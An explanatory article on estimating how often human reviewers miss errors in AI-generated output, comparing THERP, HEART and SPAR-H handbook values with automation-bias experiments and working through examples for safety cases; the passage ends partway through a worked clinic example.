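# How often human reviewers miss AI errors: automation-bias experiments compared with the THERP and HEART tables

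## What the reviewer's miss rate is and why it matters

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. When the system includes an AI model that drafts code, medical notes or engineering calculations, the people who write the safety case usually want to count human review as a safeguard, so they state that a person reviews every AI output before anyone acts on it. But a risk assessment also needs the reviewer's miss rate, which is the probability that the reviewer will approve an output that is wrong.

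Engineers can look for the reviewer's miss rate in two places. Since the 1980s, the nuclear industry and similar industries have used handbooks of human error, especially two methods, THERP and HEART, which list failure probabilities for broad kinds of task. Psychologists have run experiments in which people work with automated aids that sometimes give wrong answers, and counted how often the people go wrong too. The two sources can seem to disagree by a factor of ten or more, which is enough to decide whether a system passes.

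### The terms and the equation

Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to fail at defined tasks, for use in a risk assessment. The *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course* that Boring and Gertman (2016) taught for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes its definition from an American engineering standard, which lets analysts use "data, models, or expert judgment". Expert judgment is included because there has never been much data on how people behave in dangerous events at nuclear plants, since such events are rare, as Boring (2012) points out in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*.

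HRA produces a human error probability (HEP), which is the number of failures at a task divided by the number of opportunities to fail. Boring gives a range from 1 in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1.0 for certain failure. A handbook lists a nominal HEP for each kind of task, which the analyst then adjusts for local conditions such as time pressure or poor training. Boring puts the nominal HEPs for skilled actions at around 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

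For review, the relevant HEP is the miss rate: the probability that a reviewer accepts an output, given that the output is wrong. It enters the risk assessment through one equation:

$$P(\text{uncaught error}) = P(\text{AI is wrong}) \times \text{miss rate}$$

This equation is the definition of conditional probability, so only the values of the two numbers on the right are open to dispute.

Suppose an AI model produces 10,000 outputs and 2% of them, 200 in all, are wrong. (These figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

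| Miss rate | Wrong outputs that the reviewer approves, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 60 |

If the safety case allows one uncaught error in 10,000 outputs and the model is wrong in 2% of outputs, the reviewer needs a miss rate of 0.005 or lower. At a miss rate of 0.3, the model could be wrong only about once in 3,000 outputs, and the developer would have to achieve most of the safety by means other than review.

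The miss rate is the share of the model's errors that reviewers fail to catch. It is easily confused with the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which can be much lower. Suppose a model is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers miss 30% of its errors. If they approve all the correct outputs, an audit will find that about 0.6% of approved outputs are wrong. That figure is low mostly because the model is usually right. Calculating the miss rate requires knowing how many wrong outputs the reviewers were given, which is why Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on AI in nuclear safety review, recommends inserting known errors and recording how many the reviewers detect.

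An output that nobody opens also counts as accepted. If a reviewer signs off 100 outputs but reads only 80, the miss rate cannot fall below about 20%, even if the reviewer catches every error in those 80. Stein warns that a signature at the end of an AI workflow is no substitute for substantive review, which in these terms is a warning about the miss rate.

The two factors in the equation are linked, because the reviewer's miss rate tends to rise as the AI's error rate falls. People who work with a reliable aid learn that checking rarely finds anything, so they check less. Stein calls this learned carelessness, and gives the example of a review aid that is right 95% of the time, whose worst failures may come after its users have stopped looking. A better model may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. If a model makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle, a reviewer who misses 5% of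 the obvious ones and 80% of the subtle ones misses 20 in all. If a new version makes only the 20 subtle errors, the AI's error rate drops by four fifths, but the reviewer still misses 16. The miss rate rises from 20% to 80% even though the reviewer hasn't changed. A miss rate therefore applies to a particular reviewer, model and mix of errors, and an engineer who uses it for the next model is assuming that it still holds.

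### How much work now passes through human review

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that its engineers increasingly direct and review that work instead of writing code line by line. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

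If the AI's error rate and the reviewer's miss rate stay fixed, 45 times the output means 45 times the uncaught errors. Assuming a fixed miss rate is probably optimistic, because an engineer who spends the whole working day on review has about a forty-fifth of the time for each line that the same engineer had in 2024, when the day also had to cover writing the code. Automated tests and other tools will catch some of the errors the engineer misses, and Montoro notes that Claude also takes part in reviewing code, but we would then want to know what share of the caught errors the human finds.

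Montoro also observes that Anthropic did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The definition matters because a human error probability (HEP) requires a count of opportunities for error. If a reviewer overlooks one bad line in a 500-line change, the reviewer has failed once in 500 opportunities if the unit is a line, but once in one if the unit is the whole change. The safety case has to use the same unit for the AI's error rate as for the reviewer's.

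Anthropic still plans to rely on people. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an amended version of the filing, in which the company wrote that it does not expect to be able to safely use Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

### Where THERP and HEART come from

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, began with nuclear weapons. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented an early version at a Human Factors Society symposium in 1962. Boring recounts that Swain and his colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting data on human performance, mainly to support the reliable assembly of US warheads. By 1975 Swain had adapted the method to power reactors for WASH-1400, a US government study of reactor accident risk. Swain (1978), in *Summary of Project to Develop Handbook of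 Human Reliability Analysis*, described two years of work with Henry Guttmann to expand those analyses into a handbook. They published the final version in 1983 as the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. It was meant to let qualified analysts estimate how often human error would disable a plant's safety equipment. "THERP" here means the method and tables of that handbook, which Boring still considered the best known and most widely used in the field in 2012. The tables include entries for a checker, a person who inspects a colleague's work.

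HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, is quicker to use than THERP. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985 on the principle that every task has a basic probability of failure, which circumstances then increase. The analyst picks the closest of nine generic task types, takes its nominal value, and multiplies it for each error-producing condition that applies, such as unfamiliarity with the task or shortage of time. UKOPA (2007), an association of British pipeline operators, described HEART as a method that Williams developed for the nuclear industry, but Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, say it is not specific to nuclear work and list uses in healthcare, rail, aviation, process plants and offshore engineering. Their account carries more weight because Williams developed the method, and the task types are general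 enough to support it. This generality also makes HEART the more natural candidate for an engineer whose reviewer works outside the nuclear industry.

THERP and HEART are older than the screens on which people now do most reviewing. In a 2020 report for Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, titled *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions*, the consultancy Frazer-Nash found that companies typically base their claims about human reliability on methods that predate computer interfaces. It cited earlier work for the regulator in which such methods could perform poorly at predicting errors with computers. It also thought that methods that properly handle errors of thinking, as opposed to slips of the hand, were not yet fully developed. These findings don't show whether the THERP and HEART values are too high or too low for a person reviewing AI output, but they do mean we can't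 assume the values transfer.

### Automation bias

The main reason to expect trouble with the transfer is automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes people who favor a system's recommendation even when they can see information that contradicts it. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

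A commission error is following wrong advice from an aid. For example, an AI assistant summarizes a contract and gives the notice period as 60 days, but the actual period is 30 days. The reviewer has the contract open in the next window, finds the summary clear and sensible, and approves it.

An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a programmer asks an AI tool to check code for security flaws, and the tool lists three. The programmer fixes all three but releases the code with a fourth flaw that a careful reading would have found.

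Both mistakes count toward the miss rate if the engineer defines "output" carefully. The contract summary is inaccurate, while the list of three flaws is accurate but incomplete. A safety case that counts only false statements will therefore omit the programmer's mistake.

Expertise and training offer only limited protection against automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental studies and concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Stein, who also reviews later medical evidence, is a little more hopeful, reporting that the bias persists but that experts are generally less vulnerable, and that pilots who train on deliberate automation failures do better than pilots who are only told that failures are possible.

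People sometimes misread a gauge even when nobody has suggested a wrong reading. With automation bias, the reviewer errs partly because the wrong answer is already on the screen, often in fluent prose. There is no obvious way to include that effect in a nominal error rate for unprompted slips.

### The charge against the tables

Critics of human review argue that an engineer who relies on the handbooks will seriously overstate what the reviewer contributes. They point out that people had error rates of tens of percent in experiments with wrong automated advice, while safety cases often use far lower rates.

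The experimental half of the comparison rests on measured error rates. In one study that Stein cites, medical residents read electrocardiograms with the help of a system that the researchers had rigged to be wrong, and 52% of the residents' diagnoses were wrong too. The half about safety cases is less certain because it is inferred from the methods that companies typically use and the usual range of nominal values, 0.001 to 0.01. A particular safety case may be more cautious.

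Whether the charge holds depends a good deal on which table entry the engineer uses. That usual range describes skilled people performing a task. THERP has separate entries for checking, so an engineer who applies a value for operating a switch to a reviewer has misused the table. With HEART, the engineer has to decide which generic task type review most resembles, and the candidates have very different values.

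The reported figure depends just as much on what each experiment counted. The residents who got 52% wrong with the rigged system got 43% wrong without it, so most of the 52% reflects how hard electrocardiograms are to read. Stein also reports that clinicians in controlled studies switched from a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. That measure leaves out everyone who was wrong from the start. Neither figure is a miss rate. To calculate one, we need to know how many wrong outputs people saw and how many of those they accepted.

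## Reading the checking values in THERP

Table 20-22 of the 1983 handbook gives THERP's miss rates for people who check a colleague's work. If checking an AI model's output resembles checking a colleague's work, an engineer can put one of these values directly into the equation for uncaught errors. The value for an ordinary check is 0.1, which means Swain and Guttmann expected a checker to miss one error in ten even with no AI involved.

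An engineer who assigns a reviewer a miss rate of 0.001 has probably taken the number from a different kind of task. SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) derived from THERP, uses 0.001 as the nominal error probability for an action. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, trace that value to simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. They tell analysts to add a separate value for the thinking that goes with an action unless they can justify leaving it out. Review is nearly all thinking, for which the nominal value in SPAR-H is 0.01, ten times the value for an action.

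### The rows of Table 20-22

The table below gives the rows that matter for review. Each has an error factor of 5, so the lower bound is one fifth of the nominal value and the upper bound is five times that value, capped at 1.

| Kind of check | Nominal miss rate | Lower and upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check, using written materials | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.5 |
| Routine check, without written materials | 0.2 | 0.04 to 1 |
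| One-of-a-kind check with alerting factors | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| Check with active participation, such as a special measurement | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.05 |
| Reader-checker in a two-person team, or a second checker | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Check on equipment whose state affects the checker's own safety | 0.001 | 0.0002 to 0.005 |

A routine check with written materials covers work such as confirming valve positions against a list or reading a procedure for accuracy. In AI review, the equivalent is a reviewer who compares each figure in a draft with the source document or works through a checklist. Without written materials, the miss rate doubles to 0.2. A reviewer who reads an AI model's draft from top to bottom and relies on memory to spot mistakes belongs in this second row. Much everyday review probably works this way, so 0.2 may be the better starting point for a team that cannot show what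 its reviewers compare the output with.

Alerting factors are features of the situation that put the checker on guard. Suppose a customer finds a wrong dose in an AI-generated report, and the company asks a pharmacist to check that week's reports. The pharmacist knows that errors are likely and is doing the job once, so 0.05 is reasonable. If the pharmacist did the same job every week for a year, the routine row would apply instead.

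Active participation means that the checker does something that produces fresh evidence, such as measuring a voltage instead of reading the label on the switch. For AI output, this could be running the code on a case with a known answer, redoing the calculation, or opening the court judgment the model cited. The miss rate for this kind of check is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a routine one. An engineer who uses 0.01 has to show that reviewers do this kind of check every time. If they test half the outputs and only read the other half, the overall miss rate is 0.055.

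The reader-checker reads out the steps of a procedure while a partner carries them out, and is also supposed to notice mistakes. Swain and Guttmann gave this person a miss rate of 0.5. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a programmer who gives an agent its instructions one step at a time and watches the results. The programmer has helped to do the work and may share whatever misunderstanding led to the error.

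The 0.001 row is for people whom a mistake could injure, such as an electrician who confirms that a colleague has cut the power before touching the cable. People check very well in that position, but someone reviewing contracts or code is not in it. Only this row meets the limit in the previous section's hypothetical safety case, which needed a miss rate of 0.005. A reviewer who tests every output has a miss rate of 0.01, twice that limit.

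THERP's checking values assume that the check takes place. THERP separately treats the chance that people don't follow an administrative rule, such as a rule to check. If reviewers skip 5% of the wrong outputs and miss 10% of the rest when they check them, the overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.145.

### What an error factor of 5 means

THERP puts the probability that an ordinary check misses an error at 0.1, with bounds of 0.02 and 0.5. A reviewer therefore catches 98% of errors at the lower bound and half of them at the upper bound. A safety case that holds at 0.1 but fails at 0.3 depends on more precision than Swain and Guttmann offered.

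The nominal value is also a median, and the average is higher. THERP normally treats the uncertainty as lognormal, with the bounds at the 5th and 95th percentiles. For an error factor of 5, the mean then works out as follows:

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times \exp\left(\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ln 5}{1.645}\right)^2\right) \approx 1.6 \times \text{median}$$

An ordinary check has a median miss rate of 0.1 and a mean of about 0.16. Out of 200 wrong outputs, an engineer expects the reviewer to miss 20 using the median or 32 using the mean. The difference is easy to overlook when someone combines THERP with SPAR-H, because SPAR-H treats its values as means, as Kelly and Boring (2009) point out in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC.

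The bounds describe uncertainty about checks in a power plant. The error factor of 5 was not chosen to cover the difference between checking a colleague's work and checking an AI model's, so an engineer who uses the table for AI review has a reason to widen the bounds.

### Where the values come from

Kelly and Boring trace THERP to data from reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, along with expert estimation. The handbook also lists simulators, military data, field studies and experiments with artificial tasks among its sources. These sources give the method as a whole a broad base but provide little support for the checking values. In the October 1980 draft, the chapter on data sources has headings for data on reading displays, recording readings, working valves and operating manual controls, but none for checking another person's work. The checking values rely heavily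 on judgment, as their round numbers also suggest.

This kind of judgment has known weaknesses. In the same course, Kelly and Boring warn that people who know a subject well may still estimate probabilities poorly, and that an expert's estimate should not substitute for measured data. They also say that THERP validates at least as well as any other technique. That finding concerns the method as a whole, however, and the checking rows need their own tests. In 2018, Watson and Sides found that high-hazard industries still trusted two-person and independent checks "despite a lack of evidence supporting their efficacy".

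Swain and Guttmann made the values so high because a checker who believes that a colleague is competent expects to find few errors, and someone who expects a valve to be open is inclined to see an open valve. Stein describes a similar learned carelessness in users of a reliable AI aid. The 0.1 therefore already includes some complacency, of the kind that people feel toward trusted colleagues. The table can't show whether people are more complacent toward an AI model, or whether a model's errors are harder to see than a colleague's.

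The abstract of Swain and Guttmann's draft describes their numbers as adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants". Besides estimating probabilities, the final *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* is meant to help users recognize designs and practices that invite error, so that they can consider improvements. Table 20-22 is useful for this. A manager deciding whether reviewers should read the code or run it can see a tenfold difference, and that ratio is probably more reliable than either value alone. Using the absolute values, as a safety case must, is more demanding.

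Some engineers have already applied THERP, which was developed for power plants, to software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Introduction* describes BAHAMAS, a method that sorts software developers' errors into errors of diagnosis, commission and omission, assigns each a probability distribution with guidance from THERP, and combines the distributions by random sampling. This is a useful precedent for applying THERP to code review, but it doesn't test whether values from people who worked valves and read dials also apply to software work.

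THERP's table numbers differ between editions, so readers should check which edition they are using. In the 1980 draft, Table 20-9 gives the values for a checker who fails to detect errors, and Table 20-22 covers failures of administrative control. The draft also has a separate table for operators and maintenance workers who check valve operations performed by others. "THERP Table 20-22" refers to the checking values only in the 1983 edition, and a safety case should take its values from that edition.

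### Adjusting for dependence

According to Kelly and Boring, the analyst first takes the nominal HEP from the THERP table that fits the subtask. The analyst then multiplies it by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10 to allow for stress, the type of task and the person's experience, which gives the basic HEP. Adjusting the basic HEP for dependence gives the conditional HEP. For a tired novice whose conditions call for a factor of 5, a nominal HEP of 0.1 would become a basic HEP of 0.5 before any adjustment for dependence.

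Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes a second failure more likely. THERP has five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Each level has a formula that uses the basic HEP, N, to calculate the probability that a person fails at a task, given that the previous task failed. SPAR-H uses the same formulas, which Boring and Gertman reproduce in a worksheet.

| Level of dependence | Formula | N = 0.1 | N = 0.01 |
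|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.060 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.151 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula for low dependence can be rewritten as 0.05 + 0.95N, which is the miss rate of reviewers who never look at one wrong output in 20 and miss a fraction N of the rest. For moderate dependence, the skipped share is one in seven, and for high dependence it is half.

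Under moderate dependence, the miss rate can't fall below one in seven, or 0.143, even for a perfect reviewer with N equal to zero. Replacing a reviewer whose N is 0.1 with one whose N is 0.01 takes a lot of training and time, and it lowers the miss rate only from 0.229 to 0.151. Making the original reviewer less dependent on the AI model would lower it further, to 0.1 at zero dependence.

Choosing the level of dependence is the hard part, and THERP and SPAR-H are based on opposite assumptions about it. THERP divides work into small subtasks, such as turning a switch. Whaley and colleagues explain that subtasks this small are usually dependent, and that an analyst must justify treating them as independent. SPAR-H applies the formulas to larger units of work, which they think are more likely to be independent, so the analyst should justify dependence instead. In one exercise from Kelly and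 Boring's course, a control room supervisor reads out an emergency procedure while an operator carries it out, and the analysts rate the dependence between the two as moderate.

For AI review, the more useful guidance is about what causes dependence. Whaley and colleagues attribute it to a mindset that carries over from one task to the next. Circumstances such as misleading feedback, a heavy workload and a situation that resembles a familiar one can reinforce that mindset. They quote the reliability specialist Anthony Spurgin, who called actions cognitively connected when they stem from the same diagnosis of the same indications. A reviewer's judgment is connected to the AI model's in this way when the reviewer learns about a case only from the model's summary. If the summary leaves out the patient's allergy, the reviewer will find the prescription sensible for the same reason the model did.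 The connection breaks when the reviewer gets information from another source, such as the patient's chart.

Pressure can also create dependence. THERP distinguishes a condition that makes everyone more error-prone from one that changes how people relate to each other. In Kelly and Boring's example, stress leads to dependence if it makes operators defer to the shift supervisor on decisions they would normally make themselves. A deadline that makes reviewers slightly less careful calls for a higher basic HEP, and if it also makes them defer to the model, it calls for a higher level of dependence as well.

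Applying moderate dependence to the 0.1 in Table 20-22, which raises it to 0.229, may count the same dependence twice. The 0.1 is already the probability of missing an error that someone has made, and it allows for a checker's trust in colleagues. An analyst who uses 0.229 should be able to identify an additional source of dependence, such as the reviewer seeing only material selected by the model. Otherwise, 0.1 or 0.2 is the straightforward reading of the table.

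Dependence also matters when one output contains several errors, because each value in the table applies to a single error. Kelly and Boring note that people often misapply THERP by assigning one number to a whole task without breaking it into subtasks. For example, an AI-written report might contain three errors, each of which the reviewer has a 0.1 probability of missing. If the reviewer corrects errors and passes the report on, the chance that at least one error survives is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If the reviewer instead sends back the whole report on finding any error, the report gets through only when the reviewer misses all three, which has a probability of 0.001 if the misses are independent. With high dependence between each miss and the next, which is plausible for a reviewer who is skimming, the probability is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.03. Because the results range from 0.001 to 0.27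 for the same reviewer and table value, a safety case needs to state what happens after the reviewer finds an error.

### When a team adds more reviewers

In Table 20-22, Swain and Guttmann assign a second checker on a routine task a miss rate of 0.5, and they allow the analyst no credit for more than two checkers. If the first checker misses 10% of errors, two together therefore miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, and a third doesn't lower that figure. If the checkers were independent and each missed 10%, two would miss 1% and three would miss 0.1%. The 0.5 is close to the 0.55 that the formula for high dependence gives for a checker who would miss 10% working independently. High dependence is a sensible level for two people who do the same check on the same material and know about each other.

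SPAR-H has a rule for extra checkers, adapted from THERP. The rule counts failures in sequence, starting with the original error, so a first checker's miss is the second failure. The analyst must assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker's miss (the third failure) and at least high dependence for a third checker's miss (the fourth). The table below compares the results for reviewers who each have a basic miss rate of 0.1.

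| Number of reviewers | All independent | THERP | Lowest value under the SPAR-H rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.013 |

Assuming that three reviewers are independent gives a miss rate 50 times lower than THERP's and about 13 times lower than the lowest that the SPAR-H rule allows. An engineer who ignores the handbook and assumes independence can overstate the value of human review by far more than any plausible error in the 0.1 figure would.

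By 2011, analysts were applying the SPAR-H rule too widely, so Whaley and colleagues narrowed it. They restricted it to checkers who are there to recover from an error, stand over the operator's shoulder, and have a relationship with the operator that helps create the dependence. Their example is a checker and an operator who know and trust each other and don't use a form for the check. The original rule already let analysts claim less dependence if they documented a compelling reason.

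Two reviewers who each read an AI model's output at their own desk don't meet those conditions. The last column of the table is then an illustration, and the engineer has to argue for a level of dependence based on the circumstances. The argument for near-independence is good if one reviewer works from the source documents and the other runs tests, but poor if both read the same fluent summary and the second can see that the first has approved it.

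Very small products of probabilities are also suspect because they can leave out causes that nobody modeled. Five independent reviewers, each with a 0.1 probability of missing an error, would have a joint miss rate of 0.00001. NRC guidance recommends that value as a lower bound on the joint probability of several human failures, and Whaley and colleagues report that the bound was meant mainly to make analysts think about dependence. They also suggest the same bound for a single HEP in SPAR-H, because unmodeled causes start to matter at such levels. Their example is the operator having a heart attack, which has a probability of about one in a million per hour for men in their forties.

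### Displays that have no alarm

Table 20-22 fits commission errors better than omission errors, because it covers a checker who has a piece of work to look at and must notice what is wrong with it. For omission errors, THERP's tables for displays without alarms ("unannunciated displays") are a closer match.

THERP gives the probability, at each scan, that an operator who looks over the control panels once an hour will miss one meter that has moved out of its normal range. No light or buzzer draws attention to the meter. The values depend on whether the meter has limit marks, which show the normal range on its face.

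| Hourly scan | Meter with limit marks | Meter without limit marks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Eighth | 0.90 | 0.97 |

At the start of a shift, the operator is assessing the state of the panel and detects deviant meters well. By the eighth scan, after seven in which the panel looked normal, the operator misses a newly deviant meter nine times in ten, even with limit marks. The handbook has a similar table for walk-around inspections of the plant, in which one person's chance of recognizing something out of place falls on successive days. For continuous monitoring, Whaley and colleagues put the start of the decline even earlier, at about 30 minutes.

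These numbers are much worse than 0.1, and they deserve more attention than they get from people who use THERP to support human review. A programmer who looks for security flaws beyond the three an AI tool listed is scanning for something that has no alarm. On the first file of the day, with a written list of what to look for, 0.05 might be fair. After many files in which the tool has found everything, the eighth scan is the better comparison. A specification of what the code must do is the equivalent of limit marks, because it gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. On the first scan of a meter, limit marks cut the miss rate by two thirds.

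The scanning values don't match AI review exactly. Hourly scans of the same panel are more monotonous than reading a series of different documents, which would make the later values too high for AI review. But the operator knows that the meter has no alarm, whereas the programmer has a tool meant to raise one and is falsely reassured when it misses an error. The scanning values don't allow for that false reassurance.

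Other methods give lower values for unalarmed displays. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American utilities, has a method based on a series of decision trees, which Boring and Gertman include in their course. In the tree for indications that operators fail to attend to, the highest value is 0.03. THERP's scanning values are up to thirty times higher, which makes sense because the tasks differ. The EPRI tree is for operators who need a particular reading for their work in an emergency, while THERP's operator is looking over everything in case something is wrong. A reviewer told to "check that the dosage matches the chart" is closer to the EPRI operator, and one told to "review this" is closer to THERP's.

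EPRI also has a tree for misleading information, where the plant's indicators differ from what the written procedure leads operators to expect. If the procedure warns of the difference, the probability of failure is 0.003. If there is no warning but operators have practiced that specific situation in a simulator, it is 0.01. If they have only general training that should let them recognize the information as wrong, it is 0.1. With none of these, it is 1.0, so the analyst assumes the operators will be misled every time.

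## Finding a value for review in HEART

HEART has no nominal value for a person who checks someone else's work. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) lists all nine of HEART's generic task types, and each describes a person doing a job, such as restoring a system or responding to a command. To get a miss rate from HEART, an engineer has to decide which of these jobs is most like review. The choice matters because the highest value is more than 27,000 times the lowest.

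| Type | Task | Nominal value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar task, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
| B | Shifting or restoring a system in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| C | Complex task that needs a lot of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple task, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
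| E | Routine, highly practiced, rapid task that needs little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Shifting or restoring a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
| G | Very familiar task, done several times an hour by a motivated expert who has time to correct mistakes | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
| H | Responding to a system command with help from an automated supervisor that interprets the system accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |
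| M | Miscellaneous task that no other description fits | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

(Chandler and colleagues label the last type I, but other lists use M.)

Types C, D, E and M could reasonably apply to review. Type C fits an engineer who has to follow a long AI-generated calculation to judge it. Type D fits a manager who skims AI-drafted letters between meetings, and type E fits a clerk who compares account numbers with a form all day. Out of 200 wrong outputs, a reviewer would miss 32 under type C, 18 under type D and 4 under type E, before any adjustment.

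An analyst who decides that no description fits review uses type M, which gives an error probability of 0.03. This is a third of the value for a simple task done in haste, so the analyst's ignorance of the work makes the reviewer look more reliable. A safety case that uses 0.03 should therefore explain why neither type C nor type D fits.

### Two task types that look like review

Type F describes a person moving a system from one state to another by following a procedure that includes some checking. Its value of 0.003 is the probability that the task goes wrong despite that checking, so in the equation for uncaught errors it is closer to the result on the left than to the miss rate on the right. This makes type F a poor source for the miss rate, even though its description mentions checking and its value would satisfy the hypothetical safety case, which needed a miss rate of 0.005.

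An engineer can't work out a miss rate from the type F value, because different combinations of error rate and miss rate can produce the same value. If people who follow the procedure make an error 3% of the time, and the checking misses 10% of those errors, the job fails with probability 0.003. The probability is the same if people make an error 0.6% of the time and the checking misses half of those errors.

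Type H would give an even lower number, one miss in 50,000 wrong outputs, but it does not apply here. Its full description requires an "automated supervisory system" that provides "accurate interpretation of system state", so at best it estimates how often people mishandle correct advice. The miss rate covers only the cases in which the AI model is wrong, such as when it reports that a scan is clear and the scan shows a tumor. An engineer might still choose type H by taking the automated system to mean an AI assistant, and some short versions of the list leave out the accuracy requirement.

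### From a task type to an error probability

The nominal values apply to tasks that people do in perfect conditions. HEART has 38 error-producing conditions, each with a maximum multiplier, and the analyst judges how far each one applies on a scale from 0 to 1. This judgment is the "assessed proportion". The formula is:

$$\text{HEP} = \text{nominal value} \times \prod_i \left[(m_i - 1) \times p_i + 1\right]$$

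Here $m_i$ is the maximum multiplier for a condition and $p_i$ is its assessed proportion. The condition's bracket equals 1 if the condition is absent and $m_i$ if it applies in full. If the calculated error probability is greater than 1, the analyst uses 1.

Bell and Holroyd (2009), in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, give an example that starts from type F, which has an HEP of 0.003. The operator is inexperienced (×3, proportion 0.4), has to use a technique opposite to the familiar one (×6, proportion 1) and misjudges the risk (×4, proportion 0.8). These conditions give multipliers of 1.8, 6 and 3.4, which raise the HEP to 0.11. Using the unadjusted figure from the table would understate the HEP in this case by a factor of about 37. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012), written for the energy industry, describes taking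 figures straight from databases as a common problem and warns that it is likely to cause serious inaccuracies.

No bracket can be less than 1, so the conditions can only raise the estimated error probability. A company with unusually good reviewers can't use the formula to claim one below the nominal value.

Several of the conditions apply to AI review. Time shortage has a maximum multiplier of 11. A reviewer who sees only the model's own summary has no diversity of information (×2.5), and a bonus for clearing the queue is an incentive to take dangerous shortcuts (×2).

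None of HEART's 38 conditions covers excessive trust in automation. The condition for unreliable instruments (×1.5) covers the opposite problem, in which people who have seen an instrument fail stop believing it even when it is right. A reviewer with automation bias has usually seen the AI model succeed. The analyst can only represent this bias indirectly, for example with the condition for misjudged risk.

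HEART also gives little weight to monotony. Its multiplier for low workload is 1.1 for the first half hour and 1.05 for each hour after that, or about 1.6 over an eight-hour day. THERP's miss rate for a meter without an alarm rises eighteenfold over eight hourly scans. HEART's advice about monotony may be more useful than its multiplier. It recommends adding artificial signals to hold people's attention and limiting demanding observation to an hour at a time. In AI review, the artificial signals would be seeded errors, known mistakes that the company places in the work. These would also let the company measure the miss rate directly.

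### What a missing check is worth

One condition does concern checking. Little or no independent checking of a person's output has a maximum multiplier of 3, which Chandler and colleagues list as "inadequate checking". It applies to the person who did the work. If the lack of a check makes failure at most three times as likely, then adding a check can prevent at most two thirds of the failures:

$$\text{implied miss rate} = \frac{P(\text{failure with a check})}{P(\text{failure without a check})} \geq \frac{1}{3}$$

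The miss rate of one in three is an inference from the multiplier, which Williams did not present as a miss rate. One round number covers every kind of check, so a very thorough check may miss fewer than one in three errors. But people may also work more carefully when they know someone will check their work. If so, part of the benefit comes from that extra care, and the check itself catches less than two thirds of the errors.

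The only condition in HEART that deals with checking implies that a reviewer misses roughly one third of errors, more than three times THERP's value of 0.1 for a routine check.

The same condition may apply to the reviewer. If the perfect conditions behind the nominal values include an independent check, an analyst should apply the ×3 multiplier to a reviewer whose approvals nobody checks. A lone reviewer doing a type D task would then have a miss rate of 0.27 instead of 0.09. HEART's recommended remedy is a check by people or systems with no vested interest in the result. A programmer who prompted an AI agent and wants to finish the feature today has a vested interest, although a colleague from another team might not.

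### A worked case

Suppose a clinic asks nurses to approve AI-drafted replies to patients' questions. The replies are short and the nurses review them quickly, so the analyst chooses type D, with a nominal value of 0.09. The nurses believe that the AI model makes fewer dangerous mistakes than it does, so the analyst includes misjudged risk (×4) with a proportion of 0.5. The nurses also rarely find out that they approved a wrong reply, so the analyst includes poor feedback (×4) with a proportion of 0.3.

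$$0.09 \times [(4-1) \times 0.5 + 1] \times [(4-1) \times 0.3 + 1] = 0.09 \times 2.5 \times 1.9 \approx 0.43$$

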